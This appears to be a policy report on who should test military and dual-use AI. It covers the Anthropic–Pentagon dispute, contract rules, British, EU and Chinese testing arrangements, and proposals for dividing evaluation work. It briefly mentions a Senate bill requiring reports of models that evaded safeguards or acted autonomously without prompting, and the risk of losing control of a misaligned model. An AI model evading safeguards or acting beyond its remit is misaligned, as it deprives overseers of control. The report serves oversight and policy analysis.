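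At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a good reason to test Claude thoroughly, but it applies equally to the models that have replaced it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s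 Case Next?*). The designation under the second law stands for now.

The Department moved classified work from Claude to other models without waiting for the courts. Vincent reported that, according to Michael, it had moved about 90 per cent of that work by 10 September. Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### Who sets the limits?

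Neither ruling settles who should set the safety limits of a military system. The question is difficult partly because Anthropic's two refusals raise different issues.

Anthropic based its refusal over autonomous weapons mainly on a claim about reliability, which testers can check. The Department could specify how often a weapon using Claude may attack the wrong target, and then test whether it stays within that limit. If it did, Anthropic would no longer have a technical reason for refusing, though it might still have a moral one. A restriction of this kind is more useful if the developer also says what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction.

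Tests could also show whether Claude collects more information than its user asked for. But they could not settle whether the government should be able to watch its own citizens on a scale that was impossible when Congress wrote the surveillance laws. A more reliable model would make such surveillance more worrying. Congress and the courts should decide this. A clause in a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a law, though it may be better than nothing until Congress acts.

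The best argument for the Department is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Company restrictions could also be hard to follow in practice. The Department signed agreements with eight other companies in May. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember what each model was allowed to do, and might find out in an emergency that they had the wrong one.

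But "all lawful uses" is not a safety standard, because using a tool that does not work can be lawful. The Department has its own safety rules, including the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons, but the Department or the president can rewrite most of them. The president has already ordered an update to the directive. If suppliers may not set limits, the limits that remain depend heavily on the customer's restraint.

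The developer knows more about how the model fails, while the Department knows more about the mission and is accountable for the result. It therefore makes sense for the developer to disclose known weaknesses and for the Department to arrange the tests and decide, within the law, what failure rate is tolerable. A developer that still thinks the use is too dangerous should be able to decline the work. Once it has sold the model, the limits on its use should already be in the contract, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an operation.

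This arrangement depends on developers being willing to give the Department bad news. The Department could say that it punished Anthropic for restricting Claude, not for warning about it, but Michael's memo also cited the company's statements to the press as one reason. Another company might reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about a weakness. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Department.

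Having several suppliers should make such disputes less damaging. If one company refuses a task, the Department can give it to another, and has less reason to force the first company to accept. But the work may then go to the company with the fewest scruples, or the one that has looked least carefully for problems, which would make the Department's own tests even more important.

### The terms of a contract

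NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, addresses the fear that a supplier could interfere with a system in use. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the central requirement is that contracts ensure neither a company nor an enemy can block the government's use of an AI system, shut it down, weaken it or significantly change it. A supplier that wants to change a fielded system needs the government's approval.

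How much this changes depends on where the model runs. If the government holds a fixed copy on its own computers, as it did with Claude, the supplier may already be unable to interfere. If the government connects over a network to a model on the supplier's computers, the supplier can normally replace it or switch it off. The contract would then have to remove that power, perhaps by requiring a separate copy that only the government can change.

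Waiting for approval can delay urgent repairs to the military copy. A contract could reduce the delay by naming the official who decides on these repairs, setting a deadline and specifying a short set of safety tests. The Department could also limit what the model can access while approval is pending.

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But one of those policies is that the government's AI must be reliable and controllable. A supplier that warns officials its model is unreliable for some task helps them follow that policy, and it would be useful for contracts to say so.

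A Senate bill from October 2026 would give the Department more of the information that only developers have. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it. Subject to some other conditions, it would apply to companies that have AI deals with the Department worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions.

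Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the issue was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

These duties would improve on voluntary disclosure. But the seven-day deadline starts only once a company decides that strange behaviour is material, so a company could take three months to decide, report a week later and still be on time. The financial threshold could also miss a small company whose model is built into a larger contractor's product, depending on how the final rules count such deals.

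As Vincent describes the bill, the reports would go to the Department. The Department would then need a way to warn civilian users of the same models without revealing details that would help an attacker. The developer could also warn its other customers, but may prefer not to.

Congress may also find it harder to check how the system works. On 20 November the president signed an order telling federal contractors to notify the White House and the agencies they work for when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged, and the order covers subcontractors too. A committee investigating a failed test might therefore be unable to get the facts from either the Department or the company.

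### What universities offer, and what they lack

University researchers usually have no model to sell, so they can spend years on a question that no product depends on and publish embarrassing findings, or defences that anyone can use. They can also train people whom companies and test agencies will later hire.

Most universities cannot build a frontier model or pay for a thorough evaluation of one, and companies decide whether to let them see inside closed models. AI Forge, DARPA's joint research programme, supplies computing power and access to models for these reasons, but researchers then depend on the programme and the companies for both. Classified work also requires security clearances, which foreign graduate students normally cannot get.

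A laboratory that depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish a damaging result if the company could end that access the next day. A fair agreement would guarantee access for the whole project. It would let the company ask for a limited delay, say 90 days, to repair a dangerous flaw, but not veto publication. Security researchers already give software makers similar deadlines. The same terms would suit most defence-funded work on shared problems, except for details that identify a weakness in a particular fielded system.

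Funding can also compromise independence. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon University got 42 per cent of its research funding from the Department of Defense. A university can offer long-term research only if its funders are willing to wait for results, and the paper cites earlier research which found that the Department's move from patient funding to measuring progress on benchmarks changed the course of research on language processing.

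### What "basic research" is for

Widder and his co-authors examined how the Department describes the research it wants to fund. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department, and narrowed these to PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose documents to read closely.

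They argue that "basic research" funding enlists academics in military aims. Officially, basic research seeks knowledge without a specific application in mind. But a 2024 call for a basic research fellowship, which invited ambitious "blue sky" ideas, also required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. One suggested subject was brain-machine interfaces that could help integrate soldiers with future AI agents. Another basic research programme was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Applicants have to think about the military's problems, but can feel unconnected to any weapon because the research is called "basic". Academics' interests also shape what the Department asks for.

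Widder and colleagues also found a pattern they call "one small problem". In calls for proposals, funders praise the progress of a military technology, then cite a remaining obstacle to justify more research. Safety work could easily fall into this pattern. If a funder treats unreliability only as the last obstacle to using a weapon, it will respond to a finding that the weapon is unreliable by awarding another grant and will never decide to stop.

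The study shows clearly that labelling research "basic" does not keep it away from military uses. It does not show how common each pattern is, because it interprets selected examples rather than counting cases. A call for proposals also shows what an agency hopes to get, but not what researchers did with the money. And we would expect a defence agency to fund work that is relevant to defence.

The sums are also small by military standards. In 2022 basic and applied research together received less than 10 per cent of the Department's research and development money. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, so its share was less than 2.5 per cent. The paper describes this as a minor addition to a weapons budget, but even that sum can dominate a university department.

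Some safety research has a military use, however its authors describe it. In one call in the study, the Air Force asked for ways to train software on artificial pictures of targets so that it recognises real ones. Testers also need to know how well results from artificial pictures carry over to real ones, so that they can decide how far to trust a simulation. The same findings could make a weapon more accurate and its testing more reliable.

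### Boundaries and refusals

A university can accept military money and still limit the conditions attached to it. Carnegie Mellon requires by default that researchers be free to publish. It does restricted military work mainly in semi-autonomous units outside the academic departments, though it allows exceptions. This separation protects students who want to publish, but it does not settle what counts as weapons research. The university's computer scientists classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not put any weapons on it.

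In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, from Harvard and the US Army War College, fear that such boundaries will weaken. A civilian laboratory might come under military classification rules, or a defence programme might absorb it without clearly telling its scientists or letting them opt out. Governments might also restrict publication and travel because civilian AI is so easy to adapt for war. Reasonable protections would include disclosing who funds a project, letting staff and students decline to work on it, and moving classified work off the main campus.

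They would base stricter oversight on what a system does. A military system would qualify if it needs modern AI to work, and therefore has risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places, and if the AI also helps select targets or advises on the use of lethal force with some autonomy. It would qualify even if a person makes the final decision. Thunderforge, the Pentagon's planning tool, might well qualify, although it appears to fall outside Directive 3000.09.

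Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers have to work with armed forces if they want rules that fit how AI behaves, because defence officials wrote the early rules with little scientific advice and many armed forces say they lack the expertise. For example, engineers might train a weapon on pictures of many landscapes, including the tropics, but then adjust and test it only in temperate parts of Europe. The adjustments could make it perform worse in the tropics. A researcher who understands this would tell the army to keep a separate test for each region. If everyone who understands it refuses to help, the army may field the weapon anyway.

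One objection to making a weapon more reliable is that an army may then use it more. If an army makes 100 attacks and 10 per cent hit the wrong target, there are 10 mistakes. If researchers halve the error rate but the army then makes 300 attacks, there are 15. Nobody can say in general how much use would grow, so neither side can settle the matter with a formula. Objectors may also have moral reasons that do not depend on the number of mistakes.

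Still, the argument against refusing is persuasive for work that could show a system to be unfit. A researcher might decline to improve a targeting program but agree to measure how often it mistakes civilians for combatants. The distinction is imperfect, because the findings may help engineers improve the program. The measurement is more useful if the researchers can publish their method and if an official with the power to stop the program has to respond to the result.

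### Partnerships in practice

The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up an AI Accelerator in 2019, where Air Force staff work with researchers from the campus and from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on it. Researchers there have published a large collection of satellite and radar images of storms that both civilian and military forecasters can use.

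They also worked on navigating by the Earth's magnetic field, for when an enemy jams satellite signals. The aircraft's own magnetism disturbs the readings, so the software has to learn to remove its effect. The researchers released flight data and invited others to work on the problem. In 2023 the Air Force tested the method in flight on a C-17 transport aircraft. Open research on a general problem led to a trial that a university could not easily have arranged by itself.

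Both projects mainly gave the Air Force new abilities, so they are weaker evidence that such a partnership would publish bad news about a system its sponsor was already using.

Section 224 of the FY2026 defence authorisation act provides for institutes where universities can work with government and industry on AI for national security. Congress passed the act in December 2025, so it is too early to judge what the institutes can deliver. Their agreements could cover the points that caused trouble elsewhere, including who may publish, how long a sponsor can delay a paper, and whether a laboratory keeps its access after reporting a failure.

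## How do other countries divide the work?

In Britain, universities, an intelligence agency and a defence laboratory already study AI security in partnership, much as the new American institutes may do. Britain tests frontier models mainly through a civilian office, whereas in the United States the NSA's director has had the deciding role since June 2026. The European Union has a civilian AI law that leaves military systems to its member states, and China's policy is to combine civilian and defence research.

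| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does shared research | A civilian testing institute, universities and companies, some with defence money | Universities and companies, often with civilian public funding | Universities, companies and state laboratories |
| Who tests military systems | The defence ministry, with contractors | Each member state | The armed forces, though little is public |
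| What passes between them | Methods, money, staff expertise and some test results | Standards, research tools and technical files for dual-use products | Technology and people, by official policy |
| What they publish | Rules, tools and some findings | The law and proposed methods, with national results left to governments | Policies and purchase notices, but few test results |

### Britain's civilian tester

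The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models for the British government, often before release. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and attracting good technical staff even though companies pay more.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026 and moved AISI from there to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Being at the centre of government may help AISI coordinate larger departments, which was a weakness of the American arrangement of 2024. But the Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector adoption of AI, so the same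 department now promotes AI and examines its dangers.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in a February 2025 speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". That leaves unequal error rates, a shared safety problem, mostly to others. AISI could measure whether a model misses more tumours in one ethnic group without deciding what counts as discrimination.

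A new Centre for AI Measurement might fill part of the gap. Its contract, listed on the government's procurement site (Find a Tender, 2026), covers research on evaluating AI systems and measuring their performance, with a focus on highly capable ones. The contract is worth £10.5 million over four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year, which is modest for such a wide subject.

AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its early access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. CAISI has the same weakness, but AISI depends on foreign companies and, to some extent, a foreign government. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the US government. Kyle had promised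 that testing would not be a barrier to the market, so a bad result does not by itself keep a model out of Britain.

### Working with defence scientists and spies

The British defence ministry has its own scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Kyle said that AISI and Dstl would jointly assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier models, meaning knowledge that can serve both peaceful research and weapons. AISI needs specialists who can judge whether a model's answers would work, as the American nuclear tests did.

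The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such models bring their own security weaknesses. This was a lot to infer from the announcement at the time, because testing whether a model could help terrorists is a way to protect civilians and does not amount to clearing the model for military use.

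The criticism has become more apt since then. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), the defence secretary and four senior colleagues promised to work with AISI on tools that could rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Like other general evaluations, such a quick test could rule out some models, but it could hardly show that one is fit for a particular mission.

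The closest British equivalent to AI Forge is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO conference in November 2024. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each partner contributes. Plexal, an innovation company and LASR member, lists Dstl, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities, two ministries, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* omits Dstl and AISI from its list. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, academic research is LASR's foundation, while companies' practical experience helps show which threats need work.

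GCHQ gathers signals intelligence and also helps protect civilian networks through the National Cyber Security Centre, so it has the same conflict of interest over security flaws as the NSA. Britain has at least kept GCHQ as an adviser and partner to AISI, and has not publicly given GCHQ's director the power to decide which models need review. This arrangement resembles NIST's relationship with the NSA during the AES competition.

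Defence money also reaches universities through a civilian funder. Pathfinder International's *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence* describes joint projects by Dstl and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. One gives the Turing Institute £1.25 million over two years to develop explainable AI for intelligence analysis. The partners also pay for doctoral training, so some of the benefit should outlast any one project.

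### Testing the "military delta"

The Ministry of Defence's main rules are in a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Programmes should adopt civilian standards where they can, then consult military standards for the "military delta", the difference that military use makes. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous system, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, and test how far performance drops.

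Suppose an army buys a delivery robot that completes 98 per cent of its trips on city streets. The army wants it to carry ammunition across mud while an enemy jams satellite navigation. The manufacturer has already tested the robot on streets, so the army can concentrate on testing it in mud and under jamming without repeating the manufacturer's tests. This is a practical way to separate shared problems from mission-specific ones.

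The differences may interact, however, and an army that tested each one separately would miss this. The robot might complete 95 per cent of trips in mud and 92 per cent under jamming, but only 60 per cent under both, because without a satellite signal it estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the wheels slip in mud.

JSP 936 covers more software than the comparable American rules. It applies to tools that develop courses of action, plan logistics or handle personnel matters, and it treats language models like any other AI. It would therefore cover a British version of Thunderforge. It explicitly requires testing of the military delta for robots and autonomous systems, but testers must check any AI across its intended conditions, including realistic extreme cases.

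The level of approval depends on the risk. Local managers can approve minor risks, while the most serious go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is based on the risk that remains if the planned safeguards are "working as intended". A project team could rate a targeting aid as moderate risk because an officer will check every suggestion. If officers tend to accept the suggestions without checking, the rating is too low and the decision may be made at too junior a level.

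Khlaaf and West complain that armed forces use AI whose safety nobody can demonstrate. JSP 936 partly addresses this complaint. It forbids adopting AI when the uncertainty about its safety is too great, and it requires officials to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits. But it also lets officials argue that a system is safe enough if it is no riskier than the people it replaces.

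An average can make that comparison misleading. Suppose analysts misidentify 2 per cent of 1,000 vehicles, 18 of 900 by day and 2 of 100 at night. Software that makes 9 errors by day and 11 at night on the same vehicles has the same total, but its error rate at night is 11 per cent, compared with the analysts' 2 per cent. The requirement to test across all intended conditions should reveal this if officials compare the results for each condition.

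JSP 936 requires each large defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and send the ministry an annual statement of assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit. Those officers work for the organisations that want the systems. Large or risky projects should have an independent ethics check, but the directive does not create a counterpart to the Pentagon's operational test office.

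Practice is some way behind the rules. The directive's cover note calls much of it an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were unfinished. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow reviewed its requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and human-AI interaction. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Britain still has no separate way of buying AI, so purchases follow assumptions made for hardware.

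### A hundred models at once

The ministry has also hired a British company, Advai, to help build an AI Model Arena. The arena will test up to 100 models at once on defence tasks and assess their performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*. Testing all suppliers' models in the same way is fairer than relying on the suppliers' own demonstrations.

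The winning model's score will probably overstate its ability, as happens when a developer picks the best of several versions, and more so with 100 models to choose from. The ministry would need to test the leading models on new tasks before relying on their scores.

A competition on AI for swarms of machines, which Find a Tender listed for September 2026, could allow this because it has several stages. Suppliers who pass the first stage work more closely with military users and receive "increasingly representative data". That should improve their models, but the ministry will have to hold back some realistic data for the final tests.

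The contractor Advai had worked with both the Royal Navy and AISI, according to DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025). A contractor with both military and civilian customers can carry testing methods between them even when the results are secret. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, report that several factors hold back both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

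### What the EU leaves to its members

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so each of the 27 governments decides for itself how to test military AI.

A treaty still requires all of these countries to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but it sets no maximum failure rate and does not require them to show anyone the results. SIPRI (2026) argues that governments could use their purchasing rules to carry out their promises about responsible military AI, if they design the rules for that purpose. Many armed forces are under pressure to buy faster, which may leave little time to design such rules.

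Because of the word "exclusively", many dual-use products still fall under the Act. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to farmers and to an army, it has to meet the civilian rules, although the army's own use stays outside them. Military buyers can therefore benefit from technical files the supplier prepared for civilian customers. The Act also covers an army drone that is later used to search for flood victims, but only for that work.

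The Act treats a version made only for the military differently. Suppose a company retrains a commercial model to help an army deceive an enemy, and builds it into a system that only armies can buy. The Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply to the original model but not to the military system. The civilian evidence then covers only the original model, so the army has to test the retrained one itself.

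The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on defence, has proposed a common approach in a white paper (European Defence Agency, 2025). The paper surveys regulations and standards, including work by a civil aviation group, and sets out an engineering process with testing and evaluation throughout a system's life. An annex describes ten steps for establishing that a system is trustworthy. The agency also warns that developers build models in test environments cut off from real conditions. It cannot make national ministries follow its advice.

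Civilian projects could supply some of the tools. *White paper* (2026) argues for moving civilian research into defence systems that depend on frequently updated software. It suggests using a framework that records new safety evidence every time engineers change a program. This could save a lot of work when a supplier updates a model, but it would not replace another trial with a crew.

The same work describes KI Wissen, a project on automated driving that developed software to recognise pedestrians and explain what it saw. It calls this "structurally the same problem" as classifying threats under rules of engagement. The explanations would probably help an officer check a classification. But enemies may disguise themselves, which pedestrians rarely do, and rules of engagement can change between missions, unlike traffic law. An army could therefore reuse the method but would need its own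 evidence that it works.

### China's policy and what is known of its practice

Civil-military fusion is a Chinese policy of moving technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has led a central commission on it since 2017. The 2017 national AI plan applied the policy to AI, calling for research results to move in both directions and for the two sides to share resources.

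China's policy of military-civil fusion was meant partly to overcome a long-standing separation between state arms makers and the rest of the economy. The policy's existence does not prove that the military and civilian sectors have merged. Purchase notices published in China show that the armed forces buy AI from private companies and universities as well as state-owned firms. The notices show who supplied a product, but seldom who tested it or how well it performed.

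Formally, the armed forces test their own equipment. Military regulations that took effect in February 2022 call for performance tests, then operational tests, then assessment in service, a sequence similar to the Pentagon's. Official accounts describe these rules for equipment in general and give little detail about how testers treat systems that learn. Civilian regulators require safety assessments for many chatbots offered to the public. These assessments focus heavily on political content and do not show whether a model would be reliable in a military headquarters.

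There is too little public evidence to tell whether civilian scientists review Chinese military AI, or whether any tester has stopped a system from entering service. Claims about a seamless Chinese system, which people sometimes use to argue for faster adoption elsewhere, therefore rest more on official ambitions than on observed practice. This secrecy does not show that the tests are poor.

### Sharing results among allies

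Secret results can still be useful to other countries. Kyle said Britain would share AISI's results with its allies, whichever country the models came from, though it could not discuss them in public. AISI also exchanges testing practices with other countries' institutes through an international network, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

JSP 936 describes British support for NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which in 2024 was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard would help allies understand one another's evidence, but they would not have to accept that evidence. A senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

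Pooling trials could save allies a great deal of money. If ten allies each ran 30 independent trials of the same software without a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that its average failure rate across their ten sets of conditions was below 1 per cent. But each country would still have only 30 trials in its own conditions, enough to show with the same confidence only that the failure rate there was below about 9.5 per cent. Norway, for example, could not infer from trials in nine warmer countries that the software works in snow.

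### Does any arrangement give safer systems?

No government publishes failure rates for enough comparable military systems to show which way of dividing the work prevents more failures. Even with those rates, the comparison would be difficult because countries also differ in their budgets, the wars they fight and the models they can get. Britain relies heavily on American models, so a failure there might come from the model rather than from how Britain divides its testing.

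Comparing countries' safety by their reported incidents could be misleading. A country that has 100 failures and reports 5 would look four times as safe as one that has 40 and reports 20. Britain is considering how operators of essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, could report serious AI incidents and near misses. If the plan works, Britain's reported total will probably rise at first as operators disclose more of their failures.

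The comparison shows that a civilian body can examine unreleased models while drawing on intelligence and defence expertise, as AISI has done, and that one set of rules can cover both weapons and planning software, as JSP 936 does. It does not prove that British systems fail less often. Better evidence would come from two armed forces testing the same model on the same task and comparing their raw results. In its June 2026 letter, the British defence ministry proposed looking for opportunities for shared trials with allies, which could provide such evidence.

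## How should a given piece of safety work be assigned?

No country's record yet shows which institution should lead, so proposals for dividing the work rest on arguments about expertise, secrecy and who gains from a particular division. In the United States, the debate has centred on the role that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The objection still has force even though the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark. If the benchmark gave a model ten minutes for a task that a patient attacker would let it work on all day, some dangerous models would score below the threshold, and the people reviewing the scores would include those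 who chose the time limit.

Under the Federation's plan, the Department of Defense would appoint FFRDCs to assess developers' models, and federal agency officials with security clearances would make the final decisions. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so these centres do not depend on money from AI companies and have nothing to gain from a particular verdict. The Federation compares the plan with FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which independent assessors examine a service before an agency authorises it.

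The Federation also wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a covered model. The order contains no such criteria, so a regional power company without early access cannot tell whether it failed some test or was never considered. Criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running part of the electricity grid, would let the company find out while revealing little to an enemy.

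The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts and have secure buildings and technical staff. Those reasons address the expense better than the delay. If an assessor took 15 of the government's 30 days with a model, the agencies would have 15 left to study its findings and decide, unless the assessor and agencies worked in parallel.

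The assessors also need to be independent of the government agencies whose work they check. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centres as dependent on federal support, with a long-term relationship to the agency that sponsors them. That relationship is meant to help them give objective advice, but an assessor may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is poor. The Department of Defense sponsors all four candidates, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A Department of Energy laboratory would at least have a sponsor outside the Department of Defense.

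Much also depends on whether the assessors can write their own tests. If the official benchmark misses 10 of every 100 dangerous models, an assessor who repeats it will probably miss most of those 10 too. An assessor with different tests might find 8 of them, but would also raise some false alarms that the agencies would have to sort out.

### A civilian lead or a national-security one?

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, argued that governments need to give one or more institutions lead responsibility for the most sensitive evaluations. They worried that hostile people and states might misuse the most advanced models, and that people might lose control of a misaligned one. They deliberately left out how the US armed forces should use AI, so their proposal covers only part of the work.

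The lead institution would act as an intermediary, working inside and outside the AI companies and protecting their trade secrets. Zelikow and colleagues thought the British and American AI safety institutes had made a good start. They described the American one, under the presidential memorandum of October 2024, as a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies, which amounts to a civilian lead with defence partners.

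A practical argument for keeping the work together is that product safety and defence evaluations overlap. Testing whether a model can help someone design a virus helps a company decide whether to release the model, and gives defence officials some idea of what an enemy with a similar one could do. But an enemy might build a model unlike anything a company sells, or train it on data no company has. Intelligence agencies are better placed to find out about such models.

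Zelikow and colleagues wrote that companies "should not grade their own homework", but that government agencies may lack the expertise or equipment to do all the evaluation themselves. They wanted governments to build that capacity, with help from non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Their proposal is compatible with the Federation's, but would spend the money differently. The Federation would hire laboratories that already work for the government, while Zelikow and colleagues would also give the government's own staff the expertise to judge the results. Their plan fits the lesson of Dual_EC_DRBG better, since NIST had the authority to reject the NSA's method but had no specialist who could advise it to do so.

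They also wanted evaluators to report a model's risks alongside its benefits, and elected governments to weigh the two. Under the 2026 order, an agency that does much of the evaluating also makes a decision that greatly affects a company's release plans.

A civilian lead has some support in Congress. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent civilian office would still need other agencies to share their secrets with it.

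The case for a single national-security lead starts from those secrets and the risk of theft. Each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the model in a year, the chance that at least one of five holders loses it is almost 10 per cent. Having one tester also spares a company contradictory instructions and makes it clear who was responsible if something goes wrong.

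Advocates of a military lead could also cite Zelikow and colleagues, who argue that people who study a threat are usually the best at countering it. Vaccine designers, for example, work with dangerous pathogens. AI countermeasures may need classified intelligence, police data or records from government networks. An agency that sees the attacks could then build the defences against them.

This argument is persuasive for a few highly dangerous tests, but not for all safety work. The risk of theft is a reason to limit how many organisations hold an unreleased model, but it hardly applies to a model already on sale. The comparison with vaccines also fails for an intelligence agency, because a vaccine designer wants everyone to have the vaccine, whereas the NSA sometimes benefits when a foreign user's software stays vulnerable. The NSA's experience of hacking is also of little use for finding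 out whether a hospital's software misses more tumours in one group of patients.

### Five questions for any task

The proposals disagree partly because they start from different tasks. It makes more sense to assign tasks one at a time, by asking five questions about each:

- Who has the data? This includes examples to test on and the correct answers to score them against.
- Who has the skill to design the test and understand the result?
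- Who bears the harm if the system fails, or if the tester wrongly clears it?
- Who can check the result without gaining from a particular answer?
- What would publication give away, beyond what an attacker could easily find out?

The organisation that leads a piece of safety work, designing it and taking responsibility for the result, should normally have both the data and the skill it requires. When one organisation has the data and another has the skill, it is usually easier to share the skill than the data. A university can send an army a method in an afternoon, but the army may never be able to send the university its intelligence on enemy vehicles.

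The people who bear the harm seldom have the expertise to lead the work, but they should have a say, usually through elected officials or a regulator, in how much failure is tolerable. Concerns about publication should determine which parts of the work stay secret, but not, on their own, who leads it. For example, a set of test pictures can be kept secret while the method of scoring them is published.

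Sometimes different organisations are the best choice on different questions. An agency may have the best data and staff but also gain from a particular result. It can still lead the work if somebody outside can repeat enough of it to catch a serious mistake. If nobody can, the government is relying on the agency's good faith, and the case for a different lead is much stronger.

Knowing whether a problem is shared or mission-specific helps answer the questions about data and harm, but not the question of who can check the result. A shared problem such as hacking can therefore still need a tester that works in secret.

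### Four tasks

The assignments in the table are inferences from the evidence on American institutions, not an official plan. A well-informed reader could choose a different lead for at least two of the tasks.

| | Measuring error gaps between groups | Defending against prompt injection | Benchmarking a model's cyber capability | Testing target recognition under camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
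| Who has the data? | The organisations that use each system | Developers and their customers, who see the attacks | The NSA, with some held by CISA and security companies | The armed forces |
| Who has the skill? | NIST and universities | Developers, universities and CAISI | The NSA, CAISI and some companies | Military testers, with university help on methods |
| Who bears the harm? | People in the group with more errors | Anyone who relies on the model | Mostly the owners of civilian networks | Troops, and civilians near a target |
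| Who can check the result? | Anyone with representative data | Any laboratory that can run the model | A few people with clearances | The Pentagon's operational test office |
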